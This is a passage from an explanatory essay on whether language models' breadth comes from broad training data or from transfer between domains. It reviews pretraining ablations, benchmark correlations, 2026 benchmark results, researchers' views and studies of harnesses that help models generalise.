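after $n$ examples, where $\ell$ is its average loss and $c$ measures its complexity. The solution with the lower cost is the more probable. Suppose the colour rule has $c=10$ and the shape rule $c=100$, and that a few blue cubes in the data give the colour rule an extra loss of 0.01 per example. With 10,000 examples, the shape rule pays 829 more for complexity and the colour rule pays only 100 more for its errors, so the colour rule wins. With a million examples, the figures are 1,243 and 10,000, and the shape rule wins. If there are no blue cubes at all, the extra loss is zero and the colour rule wins however much data there is. The theory describes an idealised Bayesian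 learner, and how closely gradient descent follows it is still an open question.

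## Whether breadth comes from transfer or from broad training data

The same language model can now prove theorems, write software and advise a tenant about a deposit. It could have become this broad in two ways. On the coverage account, its training data include examples from nearly every domain that people ask about, so its legal answers come from fitting legal text and depend little on its training in mathematics. On the transfer account, training in some domains builds ability in others, so the model would give fairly good legal answers even if its data had contained very little law.

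In *The Mismanaged Geniuses Hypothesis*, Zhang, Li and Khattab (2026) come close to the view that breadth comes from broad training data. They call the best models "geniuses" at the tasks they were trained on, which now cover virtually every advanced subject taught at universities, but note that the same models struggle with long problems that look easy to people.

### What each account predicts

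The two accounts are ends of a scale. Hernandez and colleagues measured how much Python text a network's English pretraining was worth, and the same idea applies to law. Suppose that, for learning law, one token of other text is worth $k$ tokens of legal text. The model's effective legal data are then

$$D_{\text{eff}}=D_{\text{law}}+k\,D_{\text{other}}.$$

With a trillion tokens of other text, the results are:

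| Legal text in the data | Value of other text, $k$ | Effective legal data | After removing the legal text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion tokens | 0 | 1 billion | 0 |
| 1 billion tokens | 0.001 | 2 billion | 1 billion |
| 1 billion tokens | 0.01 | 11 billion | 10 billion |
| 1 million tokens | 0.001 | 1.001 billion | 1 billion |

The second and fourth rows have the same $k$. The model with a billion tokens of law gets half its effective data from legal text, while the model with a million gets almost all of it from other text. Coverage could therefore explain ability in common domains, and transfer could explain it in rare ones. A single $k$ is a simplification, because the value of other text differs between pairs of domains and can be negative. For some facts it is zero. For example, training on mathematics cannot teach a model the legal limit on deposits in a particular city.

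If $k$ is near zero, removing law from the data destroys the model's legal ability but doesn't affect its mathematical ability. Scores in the two domains rise together only when developers add data to both, and the model can't do a new kind of task until developers add similar examples. If $k$ is large, the model keeps much of its legal ability when law is removed, but removing a large domain weakens several others. The model's scores on old tasks should also predict how well it does on new kinds of task.

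### Experiments that add or remove a domain

The cleanest test is to pretrain the same model with and without data from a domain. This doubles the cost of pretraining, so most such experiments use small models.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text about dangerous biology out of the pretraining data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models scored close to chance on questions about that material and about as well as an unfiltered model on general tests. The coverage account predicts this result. But the questions depended heavily on specific facts, for which $k$ should be near zero under any account, and the experiment removed only a narrow part of biology. Filtering out all mathematics and testing legal reasoning would be much more informative.

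Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2025) instead added a domain, pretraining models on mixtures of ordinary text and computer code. In some runs they replaced text with code, and in others they added code to a fixed amount of text. More code improved arithmetic and tasks whose output has a formal structure, such as translating a sentence into a logical formula. It could also make models worse at other tasks, including tests of grammar and world knowledge. So transfer between domains occurs in pretraining, but it depends on what the domains have in common and doesn't always help. The controlled studies of reward training found much the same.

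Robotics offers a larger but less controlled case. According to Vedder's *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, GPT-6 Astra was the first publicly released model of its kind whose pretraining included first-person video and recordings of people steering robots by remote control. It could control robots on basic tasks with no further training, which Vedder describes as a sharp improvement over earlier models. Those models had trained on plenty of text and pictures about handling objects, which evidently transferred poorly to moving a robot arm. GPT-6 Astra also differed from them in other ways, so the new data may not fully explain the improvement.

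In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) extend the coverage account to what models do badly. They argue that abilities such as judging one's own thinking and switching flexibly between approaches are hard to infer from behaviour, so data that record only behaviour provide little training in them. They propose to fill the gap with large neuroscience datasets. Nobody has collected such datasets yet, so the proposal is untested.

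### Why benchmark scores rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws*, found that a few underlying dimensions account for most of the differences between language models across many benchmarks. Psychologists found a similar pattern in human test scores a century ago and named the common factor general intelligence. These correlations do not by themselves show that models have a general ability which training in any domain improves.

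However, a common factor can appear without any transfer. Let $s$ be the overall scale of a model's training, and suppose its scores in mathematics and law are

$$M=s+u,\qquad L=s+v,$$

where $u$ and $v$ reflect unrelated choices about the data for each domain. Nothing learned in mathematics helps with law here. The correlation between the scores across models is still

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(s)}{\mathrm{Var}(s)+\mathrm{Var}(u)},$$

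if $u$ and $v$ vary equally. When $s$ has variance 4 and the others have variance 1, the correlation is 0.8. Ten benchmarks built in this way would have a common factor that explained 82% of the variation, simply because some developers spend more on everything.

Ruan and colleagues found that model families differ mainly in how efficiently they turn computing power into capability, which makes this explanation plausible. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a November 2025 interview that with more pretraining a model gets "better at everything, more or less uniformly". Either transfer or broad training data could explain that, since more pretraining usually means more data from every domain.

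A fairer test would compare models of equal scale trained on different data. In the example above, fixing $s$ reduces the correlation to zero. If the total amount of training data is also fixed, so that more mathematics means less law, then under the coverage account the correlation should be negative. Transfer would raise it. In Petty and colleagues' runs with a fixed total amount of data, which are a small version of this test, some scores rose while others fell.

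The choice of benchmarks also affects the common factor. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues point out in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to specify, grade automatically and optimise for. Sutskever suspects that companies, perhaps unintentionally, design their reward training around the tests they want to do well on. If so, high scores across many benchmarks are partly the result of training aimed at those benchmarks.

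### New kinds of task in 2026

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small interactive games in which the player has to discover the rules. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the best models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Mowshowitz gives a score of 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

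The March scores are evidence against strong transfer, because the models already had extensive training in mathematics, code and ordinary text. The rise since then is harder to interpret, because the newer models may be better at working out unfamiliar rules, or their developers may have trained them on similar games. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing what was in the training data.

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. Mazeika and colleagues reported in October 2025 that the best agent managed 2.5%. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Freelance projects vary so much that developers would find it hard to prepare for each one, so this improvement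 is better evidence of transfer than a rise on one kind of game. But the projects are also familiar kinds of work, and Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments for office skills, such as navigating a web browser or making financial models in Excel.

Epoch AI tested invention more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen, and let them spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models that already knew of the method did better but still did not fully solve the task. We would expect this if training data coverage matters a great deal, but the newer models were probably also more capable in general.

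Models have nonetheless produced major new results in mathematics. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, called it the year's most important result in complexity theory. No model had a proof in its training data, so even if breadth comes from broad training data, models can do more than repeat what they have seen. But mathematics is among the most heavily trained domains, and a program can check a formal proof. The result therefore shows how far a model can go beyond its examples within a domain, but not how much of that ability carries over to another.

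### Whether training on checkable tasks will carry further

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, doubts that current methods produce useful transfer at all. "Gradient descent will not make you generalize well," he told Patel in September 2025. In his view, training finds a solution to the problems it covers, but if several solutions exist, nothing in the algorithm favours the one that will work on new problems. He attributes good generalisation, where it occurs, to researchers trying many designs and keeping the ones that worked.

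Patel objected that language models had progressed from addition to the whole range of Mathematical Olympiad problems. Sutton answered that nobody knows what the models had seen before. He added that if only one solution fits all the problems, finding it doesn't count as generalisation.

Sutton is right that the contents of the training data make these models hard to judge, but the claim about gradient descent is too strong. The transformers above the task-diversity threshold are a counterexample, because they learned a method that worked on new tasks even though memorising would have fitted the training data more closely. Researchers chose the architecture and the range of tasks, but they didn't have to choose the method.

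Sutskever argues that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and compares two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours, also does very well, and will probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks models resemble the first student, with even more practice. Evolution might explain why people learn to see and move so easily, but it can't have prepared anyone for mathematics or coding, so Sutskever concludes that people have a better way of learning.

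Sutskever's view is mainly a claim about how much a learner gets from each example. It fits the coverage account well, because a model that learns little from each example can still become broad if it has enough of them. The view is difficult to test on pretrained models because, as Sutskever says, any mistake might just mean that the pretraining data happened to give that case little support.

Patel writes in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026) that the leading AI companies are betting that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), applied to millions of tasks in thousands of environments, will produce general skills, such as making progress on an open-ended problem for weeks despite errors. Patel calls it an open empirical question whether RLVR generalises that well, and gives reasons for doubt.

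One is that models have been slow to learn to use ordinary computer programs. A program can easily check whether an order went through, but developers also need to be able to run thousands of attempts from the same starting point, which Patel calls grindability. They can copy a software project a thousand times, whereas a real shop's website will block a thousand agents trying the same checkout. If skill at coding transferred strongly, models would have needed less of this practice. Patel grants other possible causes, including a shortage of good visual data. Andrej Karpathy had made a similar argument in November 2025, quoted in Willison (2025), that the best predictor of whether AI will do a task well is whether the task can be checked, and that practice needs an environment that can be reset and allows many attempts.

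Court cases and new businesses can't be replayed in this way, and their results may take years. Patel therefore expects that models will need a way to learn from their work after release. Sutton reaches a similar conclusion from the "big world hypothesis", which Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes as the idea that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. If that is right, no training set can cover everything, and a model without strong transfer will always have gaps.

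Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily checked tasks and on open-ended ones, though they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. When they had agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. In an earlier conversation, Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra asked Narayanan whether training on games and code might transfer to domains where data are hard to collect, and he replied that this was exactly the kind of thing to watch for.

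A growing gap is compatible with a good deal of transfer. If scores rise from 20% to 80% on checkable tasks and from 10% to 30% on open-ended ones, the gap grows from 10 points to 50 even though open-ended performance has tripled. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* found such progress by testing 12 models from a three-year period on the same research-reproduction task. The models improved steadily, which a simple judgement of useful or not useful would have hidden. With only one task, though, the test can't show whether the improvement came from transfer or from more training on similar research.

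Other researchers expect transfer to grow with scale. Hernandez and colleagues' larger networks did gain more from English pretraining. *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (2025) reports that making networks larger and training them on more data is enough for them to handle new combinations of familiar parts, as long as the training tasks cover enough of the possible combinations. Breadth in that result depends on both broad training data and transfer to combinations absent from it.

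### Dividing an unfamiliar task into familiar ones

The software around a model, called a harness, can also do some of the generalising. It controls what text the model receives at each call and what happens to the output. Zhang and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses are compositional generalizers*, argue that unless models can combine what they learn, "every new domain will demand its own investment" in training data. They propose arranging the work so that each call resembles the model's training data even when the whole task does not.

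Suppose a tenants' association has 5,000 letters and wants to know how many complain about deposits. Together, the letters are too long for a language model to read reliably at once. In a recursive language model, the surrounding software stores them in a file, and the model writes a short program that sends the letters, 20 at a time, to separate language model calls and adds up the answers. Each call is an easy reading task. Nearly the same program would count the spam in 5,000 emails, so a model that has learned to write it for letters can use it for emails too.

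Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, tested this by training models with reward in one domain and testing them in another. One model was trained on collections of general questions and tested on collections of possible spam four times as long. Another was trained to find documents with similar writing styles and tested on finding similar mathematics problems. A third was trained on opinions on Twitter and tested on errors in transcripts of language models. The recursive harness transferred best in all three cases. Without a harness, the model's reward rose about as much in training, but the gains transferred poorly. After training on short tasks, the recursive harness also did well on versions 2 to 64 times longer, while the model without a harness improved less.

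*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why showing a model only its current subtask helps it generalise. A model that reads everything written so far can fit its training data by relying on text outside the subtask. This shortcut works on new examples from the same source but fails when that text changes. A model that sees only the subtask can't learn the shortcut, so isolating the subtask helps mainly outside the training domain.

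In *Testing whether language model harnesses transfer the wrong strategy*, Hurley (2026) ran a small experiment to see whether a model that had learned one strategy too well would use it where it doesn't belong. The trained model chose the wrong way of combining results no more often than the original model did. Hurley also notes that Ben Burtenshaw had reproduced the positive transfer with a smaller model.

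Transfer was much weaker when the new tasks needed a different strategy. Zhang and colleagues trained two models on short tasks and tested them on eight harder benchmarks. The stronger model's average rose from 46.1 to 48.5. Most of this gain came from OOLONG, and the training tasks had included another version of that benchmark. On the other seven, the average gain was only 0.8 points. The weaker model's average rose from 15.3 to 22.3, but it had scored 22.6 without a harness.

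The gain was larger, from 46.1 to 58.5, when Claude Opus 5.5 studied examples of each benchmark and wrote artificial training tasks that needed the same strategy but had different content. This is still a form of coverage, because the training has to include every strategy, even though it no longer has to include every subject.

A model can also struggle to combine strategies it already has. Zhang and colleagues chose tasks that their trained model solved 97.5% of the time and joined them into chains of four, where each answer unlocked the next task. If the tasks did not interfere with one another, the model should have completed about 90% of the chains, but it completed 55.2%. After it was trained further to hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of itself, it completed 77.5%.

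Larger models don't automatically overcome this kind of limit. DoNews (2026) reports on *Visual Harnesses Are Compositional Generalizers*, a study of 2,000 questions about pictures. Larger models were right more often on a single attempt, but the share of questions they solved at least once in eight attempts barely changed. Tools for cropping, enlarging and measuring parts of a picture raised that share. The tools didn't improve the Qwen models' single-attempt accuracy. They raised GPT-6 Luna's, at its highest reasoning setting, from 57.1% to 63.5%, and the share it solved at least once from 75.4% to 82.4%.

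The best models may depend less on a specially designed harness. In *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, micjm (2026) examines coding results from the company Ramp, which ran models in their makers' harnesses and in a generic one. GPT-6 Luna's score fell from 52.4% to 42.6% in the generic harness, while Claude Fable 5.2's slipped only from 73.4% to 73.0% and Claude Opus 5.5's improved. Perhaps the strongest models have learned to divide up the work themselves. But the models' training covers coding heavily, so these results can't show whether the models would do as well in a domain they had hardly seen.
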